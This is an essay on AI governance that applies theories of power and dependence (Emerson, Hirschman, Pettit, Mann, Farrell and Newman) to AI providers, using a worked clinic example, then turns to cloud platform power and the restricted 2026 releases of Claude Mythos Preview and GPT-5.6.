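# Power and dependence under advanced AI: who gains capacity, who comes to depend on it, and who can inspect, leave or appeal

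## Four questions about power, and how to measure dependence

The field of AI governance deals with the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how AI is built and used. Researchers who study power over and through AI systems ask what some people and organisations can now do to others with these systems, and what the others can do in return. Most of the theory they use comes from sociology, economics and political philosophy, and much of it is decades older than the technology.

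An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their users seldom have a copy. Instead, the company that runs the model, called the provider, sells access over the internet and can change the model, raise the price or end the service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot then switch off that copy remotely, but somebody has to pay for and maintain the machines.

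Suppose the doctors at a small medical clinic use a frontier model to turn recorded consultations into notes and referral letters. Four questions apply. The first is who gains capacity, meaning the ability to predict, do or learn things that were previously out of reach, or out of reach at that scale. The doctors do, because they finish their paperwork faster. The provider may too, since it serves many clinics and, if its contracts allow, can study how all of them use the product. The second is who comes to depend on the system, for income or for a say in decisions. After two years, the clinic may have let its typists go and booked more patients into each day. The third is who can inspect the model, its records and its failures well enough to check the provider's claims about them. Probably nobody at the clinic can. The fourth is who can still refuse. Refusal here includes turning the system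 down, switching to another, appealing to someone with the authority to reverse a decision, and overriding the system, which means stopping or undoing what it does. A doctor can correct a letter before signing it, but the patient never chose the provider and may not know that a model wrote the letter.

The answers need not line up. The clinic gains capacity and becomes more dependent in the same two years, and for the same reason.

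### Emerson's theory of dependence

Dependence is the easiest of these to quantify. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) set out the theory that students of organisations still build on. Emerson argued that power belongs to a relation between people, so saying that someone has power means nothing unless we also say over whom. A person may dominate one neighbour and take orders from another. Emerson was objecting to other sociologists, who treated power as something a person has, ranked the people of a town by how much they had, and called the ranking a power structure.

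He then tied it to need. A depends on B when B can help or hinder A in getting something that A wants. How much A depends on B goes up with what A has at stake (Emerson's term is "motivational investment") and goes down as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of the alternative counts as well: a job in another city does little for an employee who cannot afford to move. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. It is a potential, and it exists in the months when A asks for nothing. Two equations follow, in which Pab stands for the power of A over B, and Dba for the dependence of B on A:

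Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba, which equals B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. Whoever needs the other less has the advantage. If the two dependences are equal, the relation is balanced, but both sides can still have power over each other. Two partners who cannot manage without each other have a lot of power over each other, while two casual acquaintances have almost none, even though the power advantage is zero in both pairs.

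The balance of power between two parties also depends on their relations with others. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with, and who take turns choosing the game. A third child moves in nearby and makes friends with the first. The first child now needs the second less and, Emerson predicted, will slowly start to get his way. A lender with no rival whom many house builders need is in the first child's position on a larger scale. When a whole society depends on one such supplier, the relation comes close to what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, and to the chokepoints that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe.

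Since each party's dependence has two parts, the stake and the alternatives, there are exactly four ways to bring an unequal relation back towards balance:

1. The weaker party comes to want the thing less.
2. The weaker party finds another source of it.
3. The stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker one supplies. Emerson connected this with the granting of status, because prestige costs the giver little and many people prize it.
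4. The stronger party loses its own alternatives. The usual way is a coalition, and Emerson's historical example is organised labour: an employer can replace one worker, but not all of them at once.

Emerson distinguished these four from another reaction, which he called cost reduction. A weaker party can adjust its values until giving in no longer hurts. This leaves the imbalance unchanged, so the party is just as weak when it faces the next demand.

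In support of his theory, Emerson mentioned two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. He gave no figures, and both experiments studied groups, which are very different from software contracts. In his university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, Jaquette objects that a theory in which power exists only between two actors has no room for the power that goes with social categories such as race and sex. Two people who would lose the same amount on paper can have very different prospects if they try to resist. Jaquette reports that he had some success using the theory to decide which bosses he could refuse, but that it made for bad advice whenever he passed it on to someone who was not a white man.

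### The clinic in numbers

Emerson did not say how stake and alternatives combine, because he thought only observation could settle it. The following illustration therefore uses invented figures and assumes that a party's dependence equals what it would lose if the relation ended.

Suppose the clinic gets a benefit of 100 a month from its model, after paying the fee. The next best model would give it 85. Moving its templates and retraining its staff would cost the equivalent of 10 a month. If the provider cut it off, the clinic would go from 100 to 75, a loss of 25. The provider earns 5 a month from the clinic, but it could sell the freed computing time to someone else and earn 4, so it would lose 1. The provider's power advantage is the difference between the two losses, 24.

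The clinic would lose 25 a month if the relationship ended, so the provider could raise its monthly fee by 20 and a clinic that compared the two amounts would reluctantly pay. The provider could also demand something other than money, such as a new clause that lets it keep the recordings. Emerson's account of power covers both demands because he deliberately put no limit on the kind of resistance that power can overcome. The clinic can threaten the provider with a loss of only 1.

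| Situation | Clinics' loss per month | Provider's loss per month | Power advantage per clinic | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 25 | 1 | 24 | 25:1 |
| One clinic, using the model half as much | 17.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 35:1 |
| One clinic, switching cost cut to 2 | 17 | 1 | 16 | 17:1 |
| Fifty clinics acting together | 1,250 | 250 | 20 | 5:1 |
| Fifty together, switching cost cut to 2 | 850 | 250 | 12 | 3.4:1 |

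A clinic that goes back to typing half its letters is using what Emerson called withdrawal. Both models are then worth half as much to it, 50 and 42.5, while the switching cost stays at 10, so its loss falls to 17.5. A common file format for templates that cut the switching cost from 10 to 2 would reduce the loss about as much, to 17, and the clinic would keep the full benefit of the models.

The coalition instead makes the provider more dependent on the clinics, because fifty of them threaten to leave on the same day. If they left, they would still lose 25 each, or 1,250 in all. But the provider could not find new buyers for that much computing time at once, so it would lose the full 5 on each clinic, or 250 in all. The ratio therefore falls from 25:1 to 5:1. Emerson likewise distinguished a new source of supply, which reduces the power of the stronger party, from a coalition, which increases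 the power of the weaker one. His account would also cover a clinic that makes itself valuable to the provider, perhaps as a showcase for the sales staff's visitors, but at most one clinic in fifty could do this.

The two right-hand columns give different measures of how much has changed. By the ratio, the coalition has greatly improved the clinics' position, and the clinic that halved its use has made its own position worse. By the difference, which is Emerson's definition, the coalition has made a modest gain and the clinic that halved its use has made a larger one. The difference is the safer guide to how exposed a clinic is, and the ratio is useful mainly for showing when one side has almost nothing to bargain with.

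Monthly averages also hide the worst of a sudden cut-off. A cost of 10 a month may come from a single fortnight in which no letters go out. For this reason, the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who extended Emerson's ideas to organisations in 1978, judged a resource's importance in two ways. As Jaquette explains, they looked at its share of everything the organisation buys or sells, and at whether the organisation can carry on without it. A model may take up a hundredth of the clinic's budget and still be something the clinic cannot run without.

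### Leaving and complaining

The economist Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, gave the standard names to two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a country lets them down. They can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint, bargaining, protest or vote, which is voice. He thought economists had paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit.

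Hirschman's best-known point is that making it easier to leave can make some people worse off. In cases such as state schools and the Nigerian railways, the customers who cared most about quality went elsewhere. Their departure "fatally weakened" what he called voice, the complaints that might have forced an improvement. The customers who stayed were the least able to complain, and the managers did not much mind losing the others.

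Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) extended this idea using anthropological studies. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families joined another band if they found their chief too demanding or bad at finding food. Hirschman concluded that voice is likely to remain limited where people routinely respond to quarrels by leaving, and that the habit of leaving reinforces itself. He acknowledged that the studies offered little evidence on whether bands that lost members changed their behavior. The same question is crucial for customers of an AI provider, because their leaving disciplines the provider only if it notices, cares, and can work out why they left.

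For the clinics, this means that two of the remedies in the table can interfere with each other. Easy switching protects each clinic, but it also lets those with the best technical staff leave for a rival or for an open-weight model on their own machines. These are the clinics that would have spotted the faults and led the bargaining. The other forty then have a lower loss on paper but nobody to speak for them. However, a complaint has more force when the customer could leave tomorrow, and leaving is the only threat the fifty clinics have. The possibility of exit therefore strengthens voice, until the best-placed people actually leave and weaken it. Which effect is stronger will depend on who can leave, and Hirschman noted that differences in income and wealth make that ability very unequal.

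Hirschman also poked fun at an American faith in switching. As long as customers can move from firm A to firm B, he wrote, they feel that competition is working, even where two or three giant firms dominate the market. If the clinic's second-best model has the same faults as its first, the 85 in the example still counts in the calculation but doesn't help the patients.

### Power that nobody uses

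A reader might object that nothing bad has happened to the clinic. The provider has not raised its fee or asked for the recordings, so why does a power advantage of 24 matter if the provider never uses it?

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent much of his career developing an answer from the republican tradition, which goes back to Roman ideas about the free citizen and is unrelated to any present-day party of that name. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), opens with a person whose welfare depends on the decision of others and who has "no come-back" against it. Such a person is dominated even if the others always treat her well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit argues the point against Isaiah Berlin, for whom a person is free if nobody interferes with any of her options, so that every door is open to her. Pettit imagines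 a doorkeeper who leaves all the doors open but can shut any of them at will. The person can walk through whichever door she likes, but only with the doorkeeper's permission. The slave of a kindly master is in that position, and so, to a lesser degree, is an employee whose employer can legally dismiss her at will.

Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of someone's power to interfere. The test is rough, and Pettit does not claim it is precise.

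Emerson also counted power that nobody exercises. Pettit adds discretion, which the clinic's figures don't measure. Pfeffer and Salancik recognised its importance in their work on organisations. In Jaquette's example, every organisation needs electricity, but the electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell it. Two clinics might each stand to lose 25, but one has a provider that can close its account tonight without giving a reason, while the other has a contract that requires six months' notice and that a court will enforce. They are equally dependent in the narrow sense, but only the first is subject to its provider's discretion.

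The philosopher Thomas Simpson raises a serious objection to all this, which Lovett and Pettit (2019) set out and answer in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Republicans want the law to protect people from one another. The state that makes the law must then answer to somebody, or it will dominate everyone, and republicans say that it answers to the people. In an emergency, though, the people restrain the state only as a crowd that could organise but has not yet done so. If such a crowd has real power, so does every other crowd. The customers in a café could, on a whim, band together and throw a stranger into the street. Only their good nature stops them, and republicans hold that a master's good nature is not enough to make a slave free. Simpson concludes that everyone dominates everyone, which makes republican freedom useless as a political ideal because nobody can ever reach it.

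Lovett and Pettit accept most of these steps but deny that every possible group has the abilities of an organised one. In their example, a woman runs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, but none could alone. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't act until each knew that the other wanted to and they had a plan, such as where to meet. In a decent society, even raising the subject is risky. So a random pair of neighbours has no power over her, although a gang would. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South a century ago all knew that if one of them told a black man to leave, the rest would support the demand, so they dominated him whether or not anybody spoke.

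The reply deals with the café and the park. It works less well for Simpson's case of a slave with three masters, any two of whom could coerce him, but who have not yet combined. Lovett and Pettit grant that he may have every reason to fear the masters, since they could easily reach an agreement, but on Lovett and Pettit's account he is not dominated until the masters are in a position to act together. Many readers will think that he already is. He worries about how likely the masters are to combine, and the difference between having a power and being about to have it seems too small to determine whether he is dominated.

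The objection matters less than it might seem for AI providers, because a company with a chain of command and a way to close accounts is already organised. But the conditions in the reply explain why the fifty clinics are weaker than they appear in the table. Until each clinic knows that the others are angry and they have agreed on a plan, each can threaten only a loss of 1.

### Why inspection and appeal matter even when people can leave

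Suppose the clinic could switch to an equally good rival model at no cost. It would lose nothing by leaving, so by the arithmetic above the provider would have no power over it. That calculation would still leave out some of what the four questions cover.

The clinic has to know when to leave its provider. Pettit says someone can interfere with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it. A clinic will notice if its service stops or its fee doubles, but it will not easily notice if the provider switches to a cheaper model that omits a drug allergy from one letter in a thousand. The fault is too rare for any one doctor to spot. Finding it requires comparing letters across many clinics or reading the provider's own incident records. A customer without that access has to choose between two products based on what their sellers say.

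All the figures so far concern the clinic and the provider, not the patient. If a letter leaves out her allergy, or describes her pain as mild when she said it was severe, she has no contract with the provider to cancel. She could change clinics, but the hospital already has the letter, and the next clinic may use the same model. Because leaving cannot correct a decision that has already been made, she needs to be able to appeal to someone with the authority to review the letter and correct it.

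Pettit proposes similar remedies. The law can forbid certain uses of power. It can also strengthen the weaker party by allowing spouses to divorce, workers to form unions and consumers to sue as a group. Divorce is a form of exit, a union is a coalition in Emerson's sense, and a group lawsuit is an appeal to a court. For the state, which most people cannot exit, Pettit asks for both information about how the government is performing and ways to challenge it in the courts, the media or the streets. Some of that information should come from bodies that the government does not run, such as an independent statistics office.

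He was writing about governments, and his argument does not fully apply to a company that has rivals and no police force. It applies best where leaving helps least, as in the patient's case. She needs both the recording of her consultation and a right to appeal. Without the recording, she has only her word against the letter, and unless someone is obliged to listen to it, the letter stays wrong even though she knows it is. It also matters who hears the appeal. If the only people who can change the record work for the provider and can refuse without giving a reason, she still depends on their goodwill, however promptly they answer.

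## Infrastructural power: from states to cloud and model providers

A patient who needs a company's staff to correct her record is in much the same position as someone arguing with a tax office. Tax clerks have little discretion, yet what they enter in a file takes effect throughout the country. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) argues that calling a state powerful can mean either of two quite different things.

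Despotic power is the range of things a state's rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who can have a man beheaded on command if he is close at hand. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into daily life and carry out decisions throughout the territory. The Chinese emperor owned all of China in principle, but he had difficulty reaching subjects who stayed out of sight. A modern democracy cannot behead its critics, but it can tax income at source without asking anyone's consent, which Mann thought no state could do before about 1850.

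Mann crossed the two kinds of power to get four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (present-day capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Assyria, Persia, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

A feudal king governed through lords, towns and clergy, who controlled most of the means of governing. An emperor had his own officials, but their reach was limited. By Mann's estimate, an army in the ancient Near East could march only 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, so beyond that distance rulers had to bargain with local notables. A bureaucratic state is good at carrying out decisions, but outsiders such as voters and owners of capital largely control what it decides. An authoritarian state has both kinds of power,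 though combining them may have drawbacks. Mann judged that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

In Mann's account, infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen. He added, and this matters for the patient, that democratic states are weak against dominant groups but strong against individuals and small minorities, who can lose a benefit or even their citizenship when an official decides in private.

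### Techniques that spread from states to companies

Mann named four techniques that extended the reach of states: a division of labour among the state's activities, run from one centre; literacy, which lets officials send the same message everywhere and keep records; coinage, with standard weights and measures; and faster movement of messages, people and goods. These techniques are also relevant to companies because, as Mann put it, "none of these techniques is specific to the state."

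Writing is his main example. Scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamia used it to record who owned what and who owed what, and it later supported the early empires. By about 1000 BC, traders, village priests and small trading cities had taken up simpler alphabets, and their power came to rival that of the empires. Statistics began as information about the state and became a tool of large corporations. Techniques have also moved from firms to states. The Soviet Union ran communications, surveillance and accounting systems similar to those capitalist firms had pioneered.

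An AI provider uses modern versions of all four. It coordinates many specialised operations from one centre and keeps records of what its customers do. It sets the units they pay in and the formats their software uses to connect. It can send a changed model to every customer on the same day. If it stops the model from suggesting drug doses, the doctors at the clinic will find out about the change the next time they ask for a dose.

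Mann distinguished states from large companies by their territory. "General Motors does not rule the territory around Detroit," he wrote. It rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its employees, shareholders and customers. Cloud and model providers also have no territory. Their terms bind those who sign up, while a state's laws bind everyone inside its borders, including people who want nothing from it. Providers have no police, either. A provider can close an account, but it has to go to court to collect a debt, and the state that runs the court can also fine the provider or order it to stop a practice.

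Mann's concept of infrastructural power applies to companies fairly well, but his concept of despotic power, the ability to act without negotiating, applies only loosely. How much a provider can do without negotiating depends on the customer. It can impose new terms on a single clinic immediately, but a national health service would expect to bargain over them. Mann saw the same unevenness in democratic states. Companies' lack of territory is also less reassuring with AI providers than it was with General Motors, whose business was cars. A general-purpose model drafts letters, checks contracts and writes software, so one decision about what it may do affects many trades at once.

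Mann hypothesised that useful services become oppressive when people give resources to a central body to do something they cannot do for themselves, such as organising a defence, and later find that they can no longer control it. He based this mostly on agrarian empires and was openly more tentative about industrial societies. The empires also had trouble keeping what they gained, because land grants, the benefits of office, literacy and coinage all passed into private hands and strengthened groups outside the state. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent in AI, since a technique that one company paid to develop ends up on other people's machines. But unlike the emperors, who could not stop their techniques from spreading, a company can decide not to publish its parameters.

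### When a product becomes infrastructure

A product can have many users without being infrastructure. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, uses three signs to identify infrastructure: other people organise their work around the system, they need access to it to take part in something, and they cannot replace it without serious disruption. A popular app that writes birthday rhymes shows none of these signs. The clinic's model shows the first and probably the third.

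Herrera draws on the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, who in 1996 described infrastructure as a relation between a system and the people who work with it. Someone cooking dinner can ignore the water main, while a plumber has to work on it. Star observed that people mostly notice infrastructure when it breaks. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt, taking down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, cite the accident to show how much depends on a small number of cables. About 300 carry 97% of internet traffic between continents.

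An outage or a suspension, such as that of two Anthropic models in June 2026, can therefore reveal more about who relies on a system than a list of its customers would. It reveals little about slower problems, such as an allergy occasionally being left out, because they do not interrupt the service.

### Watching a hub and closing it

The political scientists Farrell and Newman study what states do with bottlenecks of this kind. They argue that networks of trade, finance and communication tend to concentrate power, whereas many scholars of globalisation had expected them to spread it. A newcomer to a network usually connects to a member that already has many connections, because the newcomer can reach everyone else through it and it carries the most information. After some years, a few members, the hubs, handle most of the traffic. Businesses create hubs to save money, and governments later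 find other uses for them.

A government can use a hub in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also stop an opponent from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical authority over the hub, and a country that has this authority may still lack the laws and agencies needed to use it.

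Their leading example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries payment instructions between banks. In an interview that Krugman (2026) published as *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell says the idea came out of their earlier work on privacy disputes between the United States and the European Union that had involved SWIFT.

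A group of European and American banks set up SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. When it sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had unintentionally created a much larger dependence on SWIFT than the one they had set out to avoid.

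In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, and kept refusing through the 1990s, on the grounds that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury decided that it could legally compel SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data to trace terrorist financing.

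In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT. The network was used as a chokepoint against Iran in 2012. A US Senate committee backed a measure to punish SWIFT if it kept serving these institutions, and the European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned it from doing so. SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran's foreign minister made reconnecting them a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual deal restored their access.

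Emerson's theory helps explain why this hurt Iran so much, because it takes alternatives into account. Iran could have traded with other countries if America and Europe had closed only their own markets, but losing SWIFT made it harder to do business with anyone.

The United States seems to have needed less European help to put pressure on SWIFT than Farrell and Newman supposed. They write that it might have struggled to act alone in 2012 if Europe had opposed it, since SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels. But when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened sanctions, SWIFT cut off important Iranian institutions despite European objections.

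Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet. The United States had authority over most of the important internet companies and could require them to supply information, but it had no comparable legal means of making them exclude another country. Successive administrations also thought that an open internet served American interests. Farrell and Newman stress that such laws can change, though not easily. Their two histories are an initial test of whether the theory is plausible. They chose both cases for their importance, so the study cannot show how often a government that controls a hub gets what it wants.

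The theory of weaponized interdependence is about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it in terms of any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which would include a company. Within the limits of its contracts and the law, an AI provider can observe how customers use its model, and it can close their accounts for its own purposes. A European hospital whose American model runs in an American company's data centre is exposed to the model's provider, to the data centre's owner, and to the US government if the law lets it direct either company.

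An AI model is a weaker hub than SWIFT because its usefulness depends less on who else uses it. A bank gains nothing by leaving SWIFT for a better network with no members, but a model can write the clinic's letters just as well if no other clinic uses it. Users of models do get locked in, but mainly through templates, software and staff training, which each user can replace without waiting for the others. There is a stronger case for treating the data centres and chips beneath models as hubs, because very large fixed costs keep the number of suppliers small.

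### When more than one country has a chokepoint

In 2019 the United States was the main country able to do any of this. *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman's 2025 cover essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes the United States experiencing the same treatment from other countries. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a newsletter post summarising the essay, Farrell gives the example of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that China had "cornered the market" in them and put the United States in a "crunch."

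Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, argues that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints. His example is the supply chain for advanced computer chips, drawn partly from a *New Yorker* article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus. One step uses lasers that hit droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, along with mirrors that a nanometre of stray tin would ruin. Few firms can do any one step, and no country can do them all. A government that blocks one link may therefore cut off a product that its own industry needs. *The Chokepoint Trap* (2026), an essay by Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan, predicts in its subtitle that the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity."

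That is a dramatic forecast. It rests on the milder point that two countries with equal chokepoints, like Emerson's evenly matched partners, can still do each other great damage.

### How the cloud companies built their position

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software hosted in another company's data centres. Farrell and Newman (2019) named cloud companies as hubs but said little about how customers become tied to them. *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) examines how this happens with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

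The study covers January 2017 to April 2021. It draws on old versions of the companies' product pages from the Internet Archive, company blog posts and press releases that mentioned AI or machine learning, and some press and industry reports. Luitse used the product pages to work out when each service appeared and what it ran on, then did a close reading of how the companies described their services and whom they were trying to attract. Luitse found three ways the companies tried to gain infrastructural power.

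Vertical integration means that one company supplies every stage, from the chip to the finished application. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip designed for machine learning, was available to outsiders only through Google's cloud, and Google tuned its free programming framework, TensorFlow, to run well on it. Amazon introduced its own chips in 2019 and 2020, which customers could use only with Amazon's software. Its SageMaker service covered data labelling and model training, deployment and monitoring. Customers who used the whole set saved a great deal of work, but they had to redo much of their work to leave.

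In complementary innovation, a company adapts the same underlying technology for one industry after another. Amazon and Google both offered medical versions of their language software, trained to analyse health records. Amazon also sold factories a machinery-monitoring system that it had used in its own warehouses.

In programming, abstraction means hiding complicated operations behind a simple command. This is common and useful, but it also hides things from the customer. Microsoft offered a tool that let people who could not program build a machine-learning system by dragging boxes around a screen. They could not change the code behind the boxes or check how it worked, and they had to run the result on a Microsoft service. Customers who used ready-made models for translation or image recognition could not open or modify them either. In terms of the four questions, customers who buy these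 services gain capacity but become less able to inspect the systems they use.

Luitse provides good evidence of what the companies sold and which products required which others, but much weaker evidence of the effects. Luitse acknowledges that marketing material is self-serving and that the terms binding customers are likely to be in contracts the study did not examine. The study also does not count how many customers tried to leave or what it cost them. Luitse writes that the companies "attempt to exercise" power, and the evidence supports little more than that. Luitse also defines infrastructural power partly by its purpose of reproducing and enforcing capitalist relations. Mann's definition does not specify a purpose, and the product histories are just as informative under his definition.

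The study ends more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it is now a history of the groundwork. The most important change since then is in what customers rent. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, describes this change in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Netflix ran its own code on the servers it rented from Amazon, but a company that builds a product on someone else's language model also relies on the supplier for reasoning and writing. Kshirsagar calls this "renting cognition."

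Luitse cites a 2024 estimate by Synergy Research Group that gave the three companies 68% of the worldwide cloud market. The estimate includes ordinary storage and websites as well as AI computing, and it excludes the chips that a company keeps for its own models. It also predates much of the recent construction. It shows that most customers who rented computing in early 2024 rented from one of three American firms, but it doesn't show who controls the machines that run frontier models today.

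### Railways, rival models and profit

Many builders of vital infrastructure have gained little from it, and Kshirsagar describes three cases. American railways consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. The owners still struggled to pay their debts, while farmers who could now reach distant markets specialised, bought machinery and kept much of the gain. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932 and lost investors more than $2 billion, but factories kept using the power. Many of the telephone companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s went bankrupt, and other firms built the internet economy on the cable.

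If AI goes the same way as the railways, the companies that spend the most on data centres could earn little while the businesses that rely on them profit. Kshirsagar thinks that it may not, because the railways faced limits that AI companies do not. A railway charged by weight and distance, under rules that eventually required reasonable rates. It could not see which farms were doing well, and it could not go into farming itself. The big cloud companies set their own prices, can tell from the pattern of requests which applications are growing, and already sell office software that competes with their customers' products. Railway track also lasted for decades, so whoever bought it cheaply after a crash could still use it, whereas Kshirsagar estimates that the chips in an AI data centre last one to three years.

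His point about prices is the weakest. A charge per token, the fragment of text by which providers bill, is much like a charge per ton. Providers earn more as a customer grows, but they don't take a larger share from a customer whose tokens are worth more, and competition between models can push the price down. His point about seeing which customers succeed is more worrying, but he says only that companies could use the information to compete with their customers, and gives no example of an AI provider doing so.

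Profits are the wrong measure of power over access. A farmer who could reach only one railway depended on it whether or not it paid dividends. The limits on what it could charge him came largely from law, and Kshirsagar notes that the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 took nearly twenty years to have much effect. SWIFT is an even clearer case. It is a cooperative that its member banks run to save themselves money, and it tried for years to stay out of politics, but the Iranian banks were still cut off. In the clinic's case, the provider earned only 5 a month from a customer that stood to lose 25.

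The objection that models are substitutes for one another is harder to answer. It seems broadly right that if a dozen companies sell models of similar quality, no single provider acting alone can do to the clinic what SWIFT did to Iran. But Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research on technology companies and human rights in the European Union, points out that several models may run on the same cloud or the same supplier's chips. If something happens to that supplier, the alternatives disappear together. The systems in the following table differ considerably in what an operator can do to its users.

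| System | What the operator can see | What the operator can cut off | The user's main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Payment messages | A bank's access to the network | Slower channels, none of them comparable |
| Cloud company | Patterns of use, and more if contracts and law allow | Computing, storage and software | Another cloud company, after rebuilding |
| Provider of a frontier model | Requests and patterns of use | Access to the model | A rival model, possibly on the same cloud |
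| Developer of an open-weight model that users run themselves | Nothing, unless users report back | Future versions | The copy they already have |

Marciniak sees the greatest danger to people's rights when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Marciniak does not treat size or concentration as wrong in itself. Rival models can make a provider easier to replace, but they don't help with the other three conditions.

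A government or a provider can end access to a model in an hour, but a hospital might need weeks to test another one and connect it to its records before using it.

Kshirsagar sees open-weight models as the best hope of spreading the gains from AI widely, and wants governments to support them with public computing and rules that make systems work together. But a clinic that downloads a free model and rents machines from Amazon to run it still depends on Amazon, even though it no longer depends on the model's developer.

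## Who gets the strongest models first: Project Glasswing and the staged release of GPT-5.6

In the first half of 2026, two American AI companies each had a new model that was ready but let only a short list of organisations use it. Anthropic drew up its list for Claude Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6, in June, came out of talks with the US government, and the company and the government gave different accounts of who had the final say.

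Both restrictions were about hacking. Software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider crash a program, steal data or take control of a machine. A model that is good at finding them helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it.

### Who got Mythos Preview

The first restriction began on 7 April, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would get access to the model. They were the three big cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four makers of devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not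 name them. The company had already used the model for some weeks and reported thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest version, later cost $5 and $30 for the same amounts. Partners would share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold the model to the others through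 their cloud services.

Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government soon became involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model in mid-April. About two weeks later, the administration objected to Anthropic's plan to add some 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, already had access. Officials objected on security grounds and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that computing was "not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*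 (2026).

On 2 June the company went well beyond the plan that officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after what the company described as several weeks of collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The company did not explain what had changed the government's mind, if anything had.

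European governments mostly lacked access to the model during those eight weeks. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials Politico spoke to, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, The Decoder reported. The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, while banks in the European Union left one meeting with advice to spend drastically more on security, according to CPO Magazine. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU agency to get access.

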